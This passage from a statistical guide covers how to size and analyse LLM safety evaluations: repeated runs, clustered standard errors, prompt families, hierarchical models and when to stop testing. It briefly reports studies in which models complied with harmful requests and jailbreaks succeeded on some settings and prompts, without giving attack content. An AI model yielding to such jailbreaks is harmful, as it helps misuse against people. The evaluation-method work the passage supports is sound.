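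| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error of the difference between strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Ning and colleagues found that, for the same number of tokens, asking more questions gave more precision than repeating questions more often. But the design with 446 questions made more than twice as many distinct search requests as the one with 174, and they could not establish which gave more precision per dollar. Their evidence also comes from one family of models answering factual questions, a task that doesn't produce the failures safety evaluators study.

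An evaluation can run out of new questions before it runs out of budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines this case for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper's planning method adds new questions first, then varies the wording of the prompt once all the questions have been used.

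Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are, as a substitute for repeated runs. Doing so changes the behaviour under study and can turn within-prompt variance into between-prompt variance, which repeated runs can't reduce. It could also hide rare failures. At temperature zero a model nearly always gives its most likely response, so a prompt that otherwise fails 20% of the time might never fail. In Ning and colleagues' study, temperature zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but left the standard error of the comparison almost unchanged.

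### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues measured B and W on recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They had 16 models attempt 99 problems five times with each of two prompt templates, one detailed and one minimal. This produced 15,840 programs, which the site's judge marked as passing or failing. The figures below are for the detailed template, and the medians leave out two models that had inconsistent settings.

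Each model has 99 × 5 = 495 runs under one template. Pooling them as independent trials gives an interval that is too narrow for the model's pass rate on new problems of the same kind, because the five runs of each problem are correlated. The same interval is too wide for the pass rate on these particular 99 problems, because pooling treats their fixed differences in difficulty as noise.

| Model | Intraclass correlation | Width if pooled | Correct width for new problems | Correct width for these 99 problems |
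|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 6.9 points | 13.3 points | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 8.6 points | 18.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.95 | 8.4 points | 18.6 points | 1.9 points |

For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. At the median correlation of 0.74, the formulas predict both errors, giving √(1 + 4 × 0.74) ≈ 2.0 for new problems and 1/√(1 − 0.74) ≈ 2.0 for the fixed set. With intervals that accounted for the grouping, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

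For the median model, unlimited repetition could reduce the variance for new problems by a factor of only 1.34, which would narrow the interval by 14%. Even for the model that benefited most, the interval would narrow by only 23%. Five runs per problem would be the best use of money only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one generated solution.

These results may not carry over to rare safety failures. On average, about 80% of the coding problems had the same result on all five runs, since a model usually either could solve a problem or couldn't. Repetition would help much more in a suite full of prompts that each get past a model's refusals one time in five. Zhou and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.3 where possible, lower than many repeated-sampling studies use, and a higher temperature would probably raise the within-prompt variance. They limit their conclusions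 to single-turn coding tasks with automatic tests.

Their advice to estimate B and W from a pilot with two or three runs per prompt is also harder to follow when failures are rare. With two runs, the estimate of B depends on how many prompts fail both times. In a pilot of 1,000 prompts from the running example, about 18 would fail at least once, but only about two would fail twice. There is a 13% chance that none would fail twice, in which case all prompts would appear to carry the same risk. With five runs, about 13 prompts would fail at least twice, which is enough for a rough but usable estimate.

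### Standard errors for grouped responses

Evaluators can calculate a correct standard error without estimating ρ. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, a standard tool in the social sciences. With failures scored as 1 and safe responses as 0, subtract the overall rate from every score and add up the differences for each prompt. If Tᵢ is the total for prompt i and there are n responses in all:

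clustered standard error = √(ΣTᵢ²) / n

When responses to the same prompt tend to agree, their differences from the overall failure rate have the same sign and add up to a large total, whereas the differences partly cancel if the responses are unrelated. If every prompt has the same number of runs, the calculation amounts to finding each prompt's failure rate and treating the N rates as N observations.

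The formula also works for groups of related prompts. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping by passage made Miller's standard error 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. The factor was 1.88 for the translated mathematics questions of MGSM and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

The clustered standard error has the same weakness as the normal interval when failures are very few, and it is zero when there are none. A clean result also gives no information about ρ. Evaluators can then get a safe upper limit for the population rate by counting prompts and ignoring the repeats. The chance that a prompt passes all R runs, (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ, is never more than 1 − pᵢ, so the limit from N independent trials remains valid. If evaluators ran 520 randomly drawn prompts five times each and saw no failures, they could claim only that the rate was below 0.57% with 95%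 confidence. Treating the 2,600 responses as independent would give a limit of 0.12%, which is too low if the failures come from a few prompts that always fail.

Published safety research sometimes treats repeated runs of the same prompt as independent trials. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how much the success rates of jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, vary between repetitions. In their appendix, they combine 1,000 prompts and five random seeds into a Wilson interval for 5,000 trials. At a 50% success rate, that interval extends 1.4 percentage points to either side. If the five seeds always agreed on each prompt, there would be only 1,000 independent results and the correct margin would be 3.1 points. The true margin for new prompts is somewhere between the two, depending on how strongly results for the same prompt are correlated across seeds, which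 the paper doesn't report. The counts are also unclear, because the main text attributes one large swing between seeds partly to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". With ten prompts and five seeds, the margin would be 13 points if all 50 trials were independent and 26 points if the seeds always agreed.

### When repetition is worth the cost

If evaluators care only about a fixed list of prompts, between-prompt variance no longer contributes to the uncertainty, and the variance of the estimated failure rate is W/(NR). They can then improve precision only by running each prompt more times.

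Repeated runs also help in paired comparisons, where subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt removes the difficulty they share. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions. Most of the variance that remains after subtraction may come from randomness in the responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed pairs of models on many capability tests and found that it typically did. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest statistically significant difference fell from about 8 percentage points with one answer per question to between 2 and 4 points after averaging over many answers.

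The gain can be even larger for rare failures. When a new version halves the running example's failure rate on the same fragile prompts, the paired test needs about 3,200 prompts with one response per version, but only about 430 with ten. This raises the total number of responses per version from 3,200 to 4,300, so repetition saves money if writing a prompt costs more than about two fifths as much as running it once on both versions and grading the results.

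Repeated runs are most useful for finding which prompts can fail. When Broadwater and Broadwater went from 5 to 150 responses per prompt on AIRBench, Qwen's share of unsafe responses rose by only 0.04 percentage points, but the number of prompts on which it failed at least once doubled to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the five-response run, 790 (16%) had *hidden failures* that appeared in the 150-response run. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 such prompts (3.8%) did.

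Both facts follow from how prompts with a low failure probability affect each number. A prompt that fails on 2% of responses has a 10% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 95% chance in 150, so many such prompts are seen to fail only in the deeper run. With five runs, 90% of these prompts get an estimated failure rate of 0%, and the rest get 20% or more. These errors balance out over thousands of prompts, so the extra runs barely change the average.

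The paper doesn't report an intraclass correlation, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Fitting a beta distribution of failure probabilities to Qwen's five-run results gives a correlation of about 0.63. The fitted distribution predicts about 1,460 failing prompts in 150 runs, fairly close to the 1,554 observed. On that estimate, the two measured rates should typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points, so a change of 0.04 points is within the expected range. Thirty times as many responses would reduce the standard error for new prompts only from about 0.29 to 0.28 points.

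For Gemma, the same fit gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 but predicts only about 210 failing prompts, compared with the 290 observed, so it probably underestimates how many prompts fail very rarely. Both correlations are much higher than the 0.19 in the running example. Repeated runs may therefore improve estimates of real safety rates less than the example suggests, at least at the temperature of 0.2 that Broadwater and Broadwater used.

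Even 150 runs can miss a fragile prompt. Eight of the 84 Gemma prompts that failed in the five-run test produced no failures in the 150-run test. More runs also give the grader more chances to flag a safe response by mistake, and one mistake is enough to count a prompt as fragile. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, independently each time, about 14% of prompts that always get safe responses would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs.

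## What changes when failure rates differ between prompt families?

The calculations so far assume that each prompt is drawn independently from a population. Prompts from the same family aren't independent, because their outcomes tend to be similar. The arithmetic for repeated responses to one prompt also applies to families, though the groups are usually larger and there are far fewer of them.

### One failing family in twenty

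Suppose 5% of prompt families fail on 20% of responses and the rest never fail. The evaluators draw 20 families at random, write 50 prompts for each and take one response to each prompt. The overall failure rate is again 1% and the intraclass correlation is again 0.19, but the correlation is now between responses from the same family. With 50 responses per family, the design effect (the factor by which grouping inflates the variance) is 10.4, so the 1,000 trials estimate the population rate about as precisely as 96 independent trials would. The standard error is 1.0 percentage point, as large as the failure rate.

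Nearly all of this error comes from which families are drawn. A draw contains one failing family on average, but 36% of draws (0.95²⁰) contain none. In those evaluations every response is safe, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3% when it is actually 1%. With 1,000 independent trials and a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 23,000. Another 38% of draws contain one failing family and 26% contain two or more, so the measured rates cluster around 0%, 1% and 2%.

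If 5% of prompt families produce failures, evaluators need to sample 59 families to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of prompts in each family.

| Families | Prompts per family | Trials | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Chance of drawing no failing family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
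| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 96 | 1.01 | 36% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 103 | 0.98 | 36% |
| 59 | 17 | 1,003 | 246 | 0.63 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 367 | 0.52 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.31 | Almost zero |

Running ten times as many trials in the same 20 families reduces the standard error by 3%, while spreading the original 1,000 trials over 100 families roughly halves it.

These figures assume that the 20 families are a sample from a much larger population. If they are instead the complete list of harms that the evaluators care about, the test cannot miss one. With exactly one failing family on the list, the standard error is 0.28 points, slightly smaller than for 1,000 independent trials. A real test can mix the two cases, because a law or company policy may fix the list of harms, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a user might phrase or disguise a request.

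### How uneven real families are

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, with four temperatures and five random seeds. A grading model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts, 20% of 30 misinformation prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts.

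Instability is different from failure, because a prompt that the model always complied with would count as perfectly stable. Copyright prompts drew full compliance in 45.9% of responses on average. The source data also had no category labels, so Larsen assigned them by keyword and left 292 prompts in "other". The percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts in the four categories, but Larsen's highest figure for any one model is 14.3% of the whole set, or about 125. The difference may be because some prompts matched the keywords of more than one category, or because the category analysis combined models.

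The gap between copyright and the other prompt families is far too large to be due to chance. The zero for self-harm is much weaker evidence of a real difference, because zero failures out of 15 gives a 95% upper limit of 18%, which is close to the hacking and misinformation figures.

Failures are also concentrated in particular prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) collected three responses from each of four models to about 225 AIRBench prompts, five from each risk category. The average failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. The worst model failed on 31.9% of its responses. If every prompt had carried that same risk, only about 32% of its prompts would have had no failures in three responses. Roughly two thirds had none, so the remaining third must have produced failures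 nearly every time.

Some of this concentration comes from the temperature of zero, which makes repeated responses nearly identical. In runs with more responses per prompt (20 to 100) and temperatures from 0 to 0.8, Broadwater found that models switched between refusing and complying on some prompts. The category averages hid large differences between prompts in the same category. Because a family's failure rate is an average over prompts that fail at different rates, a test with five prompts per category measures it poorly.

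Attack methods form families too, because most have adjustable settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one jailbreak against the model Mistral 7B with 36 combinations of two settings, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. The success rate ranged from 0% to 81% and averaged 15.9%. The attack never worked in 15 of the 36 combinations, so an evaluator who picked one at random would have had a 42% chance of recording no successes. Yet each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one combination.

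Calculated from Maple and colleagues' published grid, the intraclass correlation between attempts with the same settings is about 0.43. As a sample of possible settings, the 3,600 attempts are therefore equivalent to only about 80 independent ones. This is a rough estimate because the researchers chose the settings on a regular grid rather than at random.

### The beta-binomial model

Real failure rates don't take just two values, 0% and 20%. The standard model for grouped counts lets them vary continuously. It draws each family's failure probability from a beta distribution with mean μ. Given that probability, the failures among the family's m responses follow the binomial distribution. The resulting count has a *beta-binomial distribution*, with this variance:

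variance of the count = mμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. The two parameters of the beta distribution are μν and (1 − μ)ν, where ν = 1/ρ − 1. The larger ν is, the closer the families' failure rates are to the average. With the running example's mean and correlation, ν is about 4.2, and most families have rates very close to zero while a few have rates far above 1%.

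The mean and the correlation determine the standard error, but not the chance of seeing no failures. Under the beta-binomial model, 20 families of 50 prompts have a 10.5% chance of producing no failures. In the two-rate example, which has the same mean, correlation and effective sample size of 96, the chance is 36%. With 96 independent trials, it would be 38%. Putting 96 into a binomial formula therefore gives an approximate interval, and the approximation can be poor when failures are few.

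*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that a dataset has no single effective sample size. In one experiment, Noonan repeatedly sampled whole documents totalling about 1,000 sentences and used those sentences to set a cut-off on a score. When the cut-off was set at the median, the sample fixed its position in the population about as well as 217 independent sentences would have, compared with 621 at the 95th percentile. Noonan warns that putting an estimated effective size into a formula for independent samples doesn't automatically give a valid guarantee.

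The correlation is also hard to estimate. In the same experiment, two standard estimators gave 0.027 and 0.050 at the 95th percentile, even though the collection had 946 documents. The second value would have understated the effective sample size by 31%. Noonan lists few groups, uneven group sizes and rare outcomes as causes of unstable estimates, and a red-team evaluation often has all three.

In the running example with 20 families, the clustered standard error can be badly wrong. It is zero if the draw contains no failing family, 0.97 points if it contains one family with ten failures, and 1.34 points if it contains two such families. The correct value is 1.01 points in every case. The 36% of draws with no failing family produce an interval from 0% to 0%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 64% of the time.

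Uneven family sizes increase the loss of information. If ten of the 20 families have 10 prompts and the other ten have 90, the average is still 50, but most responses come from the large families. The design effect then depends on the size-weighted average family size, Σm²/Σm, which is 82. This raises the design effect from 10.4 to 16.5, so the 1,000 trials are worth about 60 independent ones.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to test intervals for grouped questions, drawing each group's success rate from a beta distribution. In small samples, the ordinary normal interval and its clustered version both contained the true overall rate less often than they should have. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model contained it as often as it should have. To compute this interval, they drew many pairs of an overall rate and a value of ν from their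 priors, weighted each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts, and resampled the pairs according to those weights. The interval is the middle range of the resampled overall rates.

That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and priors that the method assumes. When they generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian method generally still did no worse than the normal methods. But its prior treats a failure rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%, and that choice can noticeably affect the result when there are only a handful of failing families.

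### Choosing the weights

When families differ, the overall rate depends on how much each one counts. If family j has measured failure rate pⱼ from nⱼ independent trials and weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to one, then:

overall rate = Σwⱼpⱼ

standard error = √(Σwⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ)

This standard error applies to a fixed list of families. Dividing all failures by all trials also weights each family, by its share of the trials. Those shares often reflect how easy the prompts were to write or collect.

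The choice can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose their true failure rates on two families are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright requests | 8% | 4% |
| Hacking requests | 1% | 3% |
| Overall, with equal weights | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Overall, with 10% copyright and 90% hacking | 1.7% | 3.1% |

Model B is safer than model A once copyright requests make up more than a third of the total. More trials would not show which model is safer, since these are already the true failure rates.

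Software engineers have a standard way to choose the weights, the *operational profile*, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in actual use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They weight each subdomain by its share of use within its domain, then each domain by its share of all use. If those shares are uncertain, the weights can themselves be probability distributions. They point out that Miller's method has no explicit profile and implicitly assumes that the test questions represent real use.

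Changing how questions are weighted can shift a result by more than the random error. Noonan analysed 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, with between 8 and 135 per question. The share of partial solutions scoring below a certain cut-off was 89.1% when every solution counted equally and 84.1% when every question counted equally. Questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores, so counting by solution gave low scores more influence.

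Weighting each prompt family's failure rate by its share of usage suits a forecast for ordinary users. For deliberate misuse, the relevant rate is that of the family with the highest failure rate, however rare those prompts are in ordinary traffic.

### Pooled limits and family limits

When an evaluation finds no failures, the upper limit it supports for the failure rate depends on what the evaluators want to claim. Suppose they collect 50 responses from each of 20 prompt families, all 1,000 responses are safe, and the prompts in each family are a random sample of that family.

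| What the claim covers | What counts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over these 20 families, equally weighted | 1,000 trials | 0.30% |
| One particular family among the 20 | 50 trials | 5.8% |
| Average over the population from which the families came | 20 families | 13.9% |

The first two limits are consistent, because if one family failed on 5.8% of responses and the other 19 never failed, the average across all 20 would be 0.29%. If a report gives only the pooled limit, one kind of request could still elicit a failure about once in seventeen attempts.

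The third limit counts each clean family only once because a family might always fail or never fail. The safe limit for repeated runs likewise counts each prompt once. Evaluators could justify a lower limit if they had good evidence that failing families fail only part of the time, but a clean result alone doesn't provide that evidence.

Evaluators who make a separate claim about each family also have to allow for the number of claims. If none of the 20 families produces a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that every family's failure rate is below 5.8%, because if even one family's rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures at all would be less than 5%. That confidence no longer holds when some families produce failures and the report lists the others as below 5.8%. Suppose all 20 families actually fail on just over 5.8% of responses. Each has almost a 5% chance of producing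 no failures, so the report has about a 64% chance of wrongly placing at least one family below 5.8%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With 20 families, the permitted error is 0.25% per claim, and the upper limit on the failure rate of a family with no observed failures rises from 5.8% to 11.3%. Evaluators need 100 trials per family, twice as many as before, to bring that limit back to 5.8%.

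Kaur applies the requirement of 299 clean trials at a 1% failure rate to each harm category separately. Published suites are small by this standard. If a suite the size of AdvBench were divided evenly among ten categories, each would have 52 prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate of a category with no failures would be 5.6%, even before correcting for multiple claims. With five prompts per category, as in Broadwater's test, the limit would be 45%, no matter how many times the evaluators repeated each prompt.

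### Sharing information between families

With 50 trials per family, some differences in measured failure rate will be due to chance. If all 20 families had the same 1% failure rate, ranking them by measured rate would reflect only chance. On average, about 12 families would have no failures, and nearly two would have at least two failures, a measured rate of 4% or more.

A *hierarchical model* reduces this noise by estimating the family rates together. It treats them as draws from a common distribution, such as the beta distribution above, and estimates that distribution from all the families. If a family has k failures in n trials, its estimated rate is:

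(k + μν) / (n + ν)

The formula is a weighted average of the family's own rate, k/n, and the overall average, μ, which counts as much as ν additional trials. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It pulls the estimate further towards μ for a family with few trials than for one with many. The table assumes that μ is 1%.

| Family's result | Its own rate | Estimate if families differ widely (ν = 4.2) | Estimate if families are thought to be alike (ν = 200) |
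|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 50 trials | 20% | 18.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 failure in 5 trials | 20% | 11.3% | 1.5% |
| No failures in 50 trials | 0% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate both μ and ν from the data, and share information only where they expect it to be relevant. For example, results on Python programming affect the estimate for C++ but not the estimate for law. Because the priors on μ and ν can affect the answer, they use a range of priors and report the highest and lowest results. Their method assumes that the scoring is correct and that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

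Such models require the prompts to be grouped. Where a suite has no reliable labels, as in Larsen's data, a program can group the prompts by similarity. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) clusters prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and builds a hierarchical model on those clusters. But similar prompts can have different failure rates, so the clusters may not capture the feature that makes some prompts dangerous.

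The main objection to partial pooling in safety work is that it pulls an exceptional family's estimate towards the average, when that family is often the one evaluators most need to find. In the table, a family that failed on 10 of 50 responses has an estimated failure rate of only 4.8% when ν is 200. A model that estimates ν from the data would avoid this mistake, because ten failures in one family and none in the other 19 are strong evidence that the families differ. But even this model can miss a family that fails often if it has had only a few trials. Such a family may show one failure or none, and its estimate will then depend mostly on the other families.

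Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, avoid the problem by giving each prompt its own beta distribution, with no information shared between prompts. They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and found that it refused most of them more than 95% of the time. They calculated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A statistical model that assumed the prompts were similar would have pulled its estimate of that prompt's refusal rate up towards the others. Keeping the prompts separate means that each one needs enough runs of its own, and Kher and colleagues suggest sharing information between prompts in future work.

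Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by using the two kinds of estimate for different purposes. Partial pooling gives better estimates on average across all families, which helps in forecasting an overall rate. To show that a particular family is safe, evaluators need that family's own failure count and upper limit. If a family has one failure in five trials, the two-sided 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, and only more trials on that family can show whether its rate is unusual.

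## How can one tell that an estimate has stabilised, and may the run then stop?

The sample-size formulas require a guess at the failure rate and at how strongly failures cluster, but evaluators often know neither before they start. Many therefore watch the results for *stabilisation*, the point after which further trials change the estimate by less than a stated tolerance. If they could recognise that point, they could stop and save the rest of the budget.

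### Four methods in use

The simplest method is to plot the running rate. After each trial, evaluators divide the failures so far by the trials so far, and they call the estimate stable when the line levels off. The order of the trials is fixed, and each point includes every earlier result.

Subsampling starts from a large, fixed pool of finished trials. Evaluators draw a few results at random, calculate the rate, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. They do the same with increasingly large subsamples and plot how much the rate varies at each size. *RAS* (2026) used this method for a safety score based on how closely a model's internal activity lines up with a direction associated with refusal. It drew 1,000 subsamples of each size from pools of 200 prompts.

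A related method measures how often a subsample gives the same answer as the full, fixed pool of results. Evaluators use the whole pool to assign each prompt a fixed answer, such as its most common label, and then compare the subsample's answer with it.

Evaluators can also recalculate a confidence or credible interval after each batch and track its width. The statistical model behind the interval stays fixed, and if that model is right, the width shows how far the estimate may be from the true rate. The other three methods only compare the collected data with subsets of it.

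### Larsen's majority labels

Larsen ran 876 prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each, giving 20 responses per prompt. To measure how well smaller samples agreed with the full 20 for Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen drew some of a prompt's labels without replacement and compared the most common label in the sample (refusal, partial help or compliance) with the most common of all 20. A second analysis kept the temperature fixed and compared subsamples with the five responses at that temperature.

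| Responses drawn per prompt | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt to reach 95% agreement when temperatures are pooled. To exceed 97%, Larsen recommends either ten pooled responses, or one response at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and all five at higher temperatures.

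The 100% entries are guaranteed, as Larsen notes, because the subsample is then the whole pool. Overlap with the pool also raises the entries just before them. Suppose a model were equally likely to refuse or comply on every prompt. One label drawn from five responses would match the majority of all five 69% of the time, and the majority of three would match it 81% of the time. Yet a fresh set of five responses would have the same majority label only half the time. The five-seed result therefore gives no evidence that five responses are enough at high temperatures.

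A majority label also hides the failures that matter most in a safety test. In the running example, 5% of prompts fail on 20% of responses. A single response per prompt would match the majority label from 20 responses about 99% of the time, and the majority of three would match it 99.5% of the time. But the majority label for every prompt would almost certainly be "safe", so the method would quickly settle on a failure rate of zero.

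Larsen's data contain such prompts. Across the four models, 454 combinations of prompt and model produced full compliance at least once. In about 31% of these, an attacker would need more than five attempts on average to get full compliance, so the model fully complied in less than a fifth of its responses. At that rate, full compliance cannot be the most common of three labels.

### The finding of 20 to 50 responses

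*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that estimated failure probabilities settle after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. Broadwater's paper on repeated prompt sampling, cited earlier for figures on how failures concentrate in particular prompts, gives the same range.

The two papers are not independent evidence, because they almost certainly share at least their calibration data. Both report calibrating the method on Gemma 3N E4B, with the same failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Both then compare the same four models with the same number of runs at each temperature. The papers give different sizes for the main prompt set, about 90 and about 225, although both used five prompts per category. The paper that gives about 90 lists 18 categories, which is consistent with its figure.

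Neither paper defines how much an estimate can move and still count as stable. The number of runs also limited what Broadwater could observe. The main comparison used 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The second paper reports that estimates settle more slowly at higher temperatures, but those temperatures had the fewest runs.

Even 50 responses give only a rough estimate of a single prompt's failure rate. If a prompt fails 20% of the time, its measured rate has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points after 20 responses, 5.7 after 50 and 4.0 after 100. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no failures in 50 responses.

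An average over many prompts is much steadier. With 90 prompts like those in the running example, the standard error of the rate on those same prompts falls from 0.21 points at 20 responses per prompt to 0.13 at 50. The standard error for the wider population of prompts falls only from 0.51 to 0.48 points, because it depends mostly on which 90 prompts the evaluators drew. A plot of the estimate against the number of repeats can therefore level off at a value that is wrong for new prompts.

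The second paper also says that measured failure rates rise from near zero as responses accumulate, so shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. That is true of the share of prompts seen to fail, but not of the share of responses that fail. In the other paper, Broadwater describes the calibration averages as already above zero at one response per prompt.

### Why the recommended numbers differ

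Larsen's three responses and Broadwater's 20 to 50 are meant for different targets. The table shows how much the required number depends on the target for the running example's fragile prompts, which fail 20% of the time.

| Target | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The right majority label for one fragile prompt, with 95% probability | 7 responses |
| At least one failure on one fragile prompt, with 95% probability | 14 responses |
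| That prompt's failure probability to within 10 percentage points | 62 responses |
| That prompt's failure probability to within 5 percentage points | 246 responses |
| The overall 1% rate to within a fifth of its value | 9,508 prompts, one response each |

The margins are at 95% confidence, and the majority label is taken over an odd number of responses so ties can't occur. A recommendation of "ten samples" means little without both the quantity being estimated and the tolerance.

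### Why curves level off anyway

The standard error of a rate is proportional to 1/√n, so going from 25 trials to 100 halves it, and so does going from 2,500 to 10,000. The curve has no natural point where it levels off. Drawn at the same width, the stretch from 100 to 10,000 trials looks exactly like the stretch from 1 to 100 once its vertical axis is magnified ten times, so where the curve seems to level off depends on where the axes end.

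An example from outside safety research shows how easily people see a bend in a smooth curve. Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had a model score one photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times. They drew subsets of increasing size and found that the error fell roughly as 1/√n. They still judged that it settled at about 50 runs, where the slope looked negligible, and used 50 runs per image in the study.

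Fifty runs may well be enough for their purpose. The readability score was 9 in 4,324 of the 5,000 runs and 8 in the rest, so the standard error after 50 runs is about 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. But the case for stopping there depends on how much precision they need, because 200 runs would still halve the error.

Subsampling adds a second illusion. If a pool contains N independent results, the typical difference between a random subsample of n results and the full pool is:

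true standard error of the subsample × √(1 − n/N)

The factor is 0.71 when the subsample is half the pool, 0.32 when it is nine tenths, and zero when it is the whole pool, however inaccurate the pool is. Hirschenberger and colleagues also tested how many images per course they needed to recover the correlation between board readability and student ratings. They found very little error after 25 to 30 images, but the courses had 47 images on average, so 30 was nearly two thirds of the pool. The team also averaged 5,000 draws at each size, which hides the scatter a researcher with a single draw would face.

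*RAS* avoids most of this problem because it uses 11 prompts of each type from pools of 200, where the factor is 0.97. It presents 11 as a compromise between running fewer prompts and getting a more precise estimate. That number doesn't carry over to rare failures, because *RAS* scores each prompt on a continuous scale. With a pass-or-fail result and a 1% failure rate, 11 trials would show no failures about 90% of the time.

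A running rate also levels off because each new trial is averaged with all the earlier ones. The thousandth trial can move it by at most 0.1 percentage points. At a 1% failure rate, the running rate typically moves by 0.10 points over the last 100 of 1,000 trials, while its standard error after all 1,000 is 0.31 points, about three times as large. An unlucky early stretch can keep the rate too high or too low long after the line looks flat.

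The worst case is a false plateau at zero, which can occur when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of runs have no failures in their first 100 trials, and at 0.1%, 90% have none. The running rate in these runs stays at 0% throughout those trials, and every subsample has the same rate as the pool. If the first failure then comes on trial 101, the running rate jumps to about 1%.

Tracking a proper interval gives some protection, since it keeps some width even when no trial has failed. But a tolerance in percentage points can still stop the run too soon. The 95% Wilson interval becomes narrower than five points after only 73 trials without a failure, and a model with a 1% failure rate has a 48% chance of producing such a run. The resulting interval, from 0% to 5%, is valid but too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%.

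### Checking stability with fresh trials

A sound check compares new data with new data and sets the tolerance in advance.

1. Choose the rate to estimate, the population it covers and the tolerance before the run. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, for example, the standard error must be about 0.10 points.
2. Run several independent batches of the same size, such as ten batches of 1,000 trials. Draw new prompts and use new random seeds for each batch. If the claim extends beyond the prompt families in the test, draw new families too.
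3. Calculate the failure rate in each batch and the standard deviation of the ten rates. Divide that standard deviation by √10 to get the standard error of the combined rate.
4. If the standard error is too large, multiply the number of trials by the square of the ratio between the actual and the permitted error. An error twice the permitted size calls for four times as many trials.
5. Run the larger evaluation from scratch and estimate the rate from the new trials alone.

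If all the trials are independent, the standard error in this example is 0.31 points for each batch and 0.10 points for the combined rate, which just meets the tolerance. If failures cluster, the batch rates will be further apart, and the check will show the extra error even if the evaluators didn't know about the clustering.

The last step matters because, when failures are rare, a set of batches that happens to contain few failures has both a low rate and a small spread. Evaluators who keep the first data whenever the spread looks small would keep too many low estimates. The spread is also imprecise, typically off by about a quarter with ten batches. With only a handful of failures in total, it is of little use, and an upper limit on the failure rate is more useful than any statement about stability.

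### How early stopping biases the estimate

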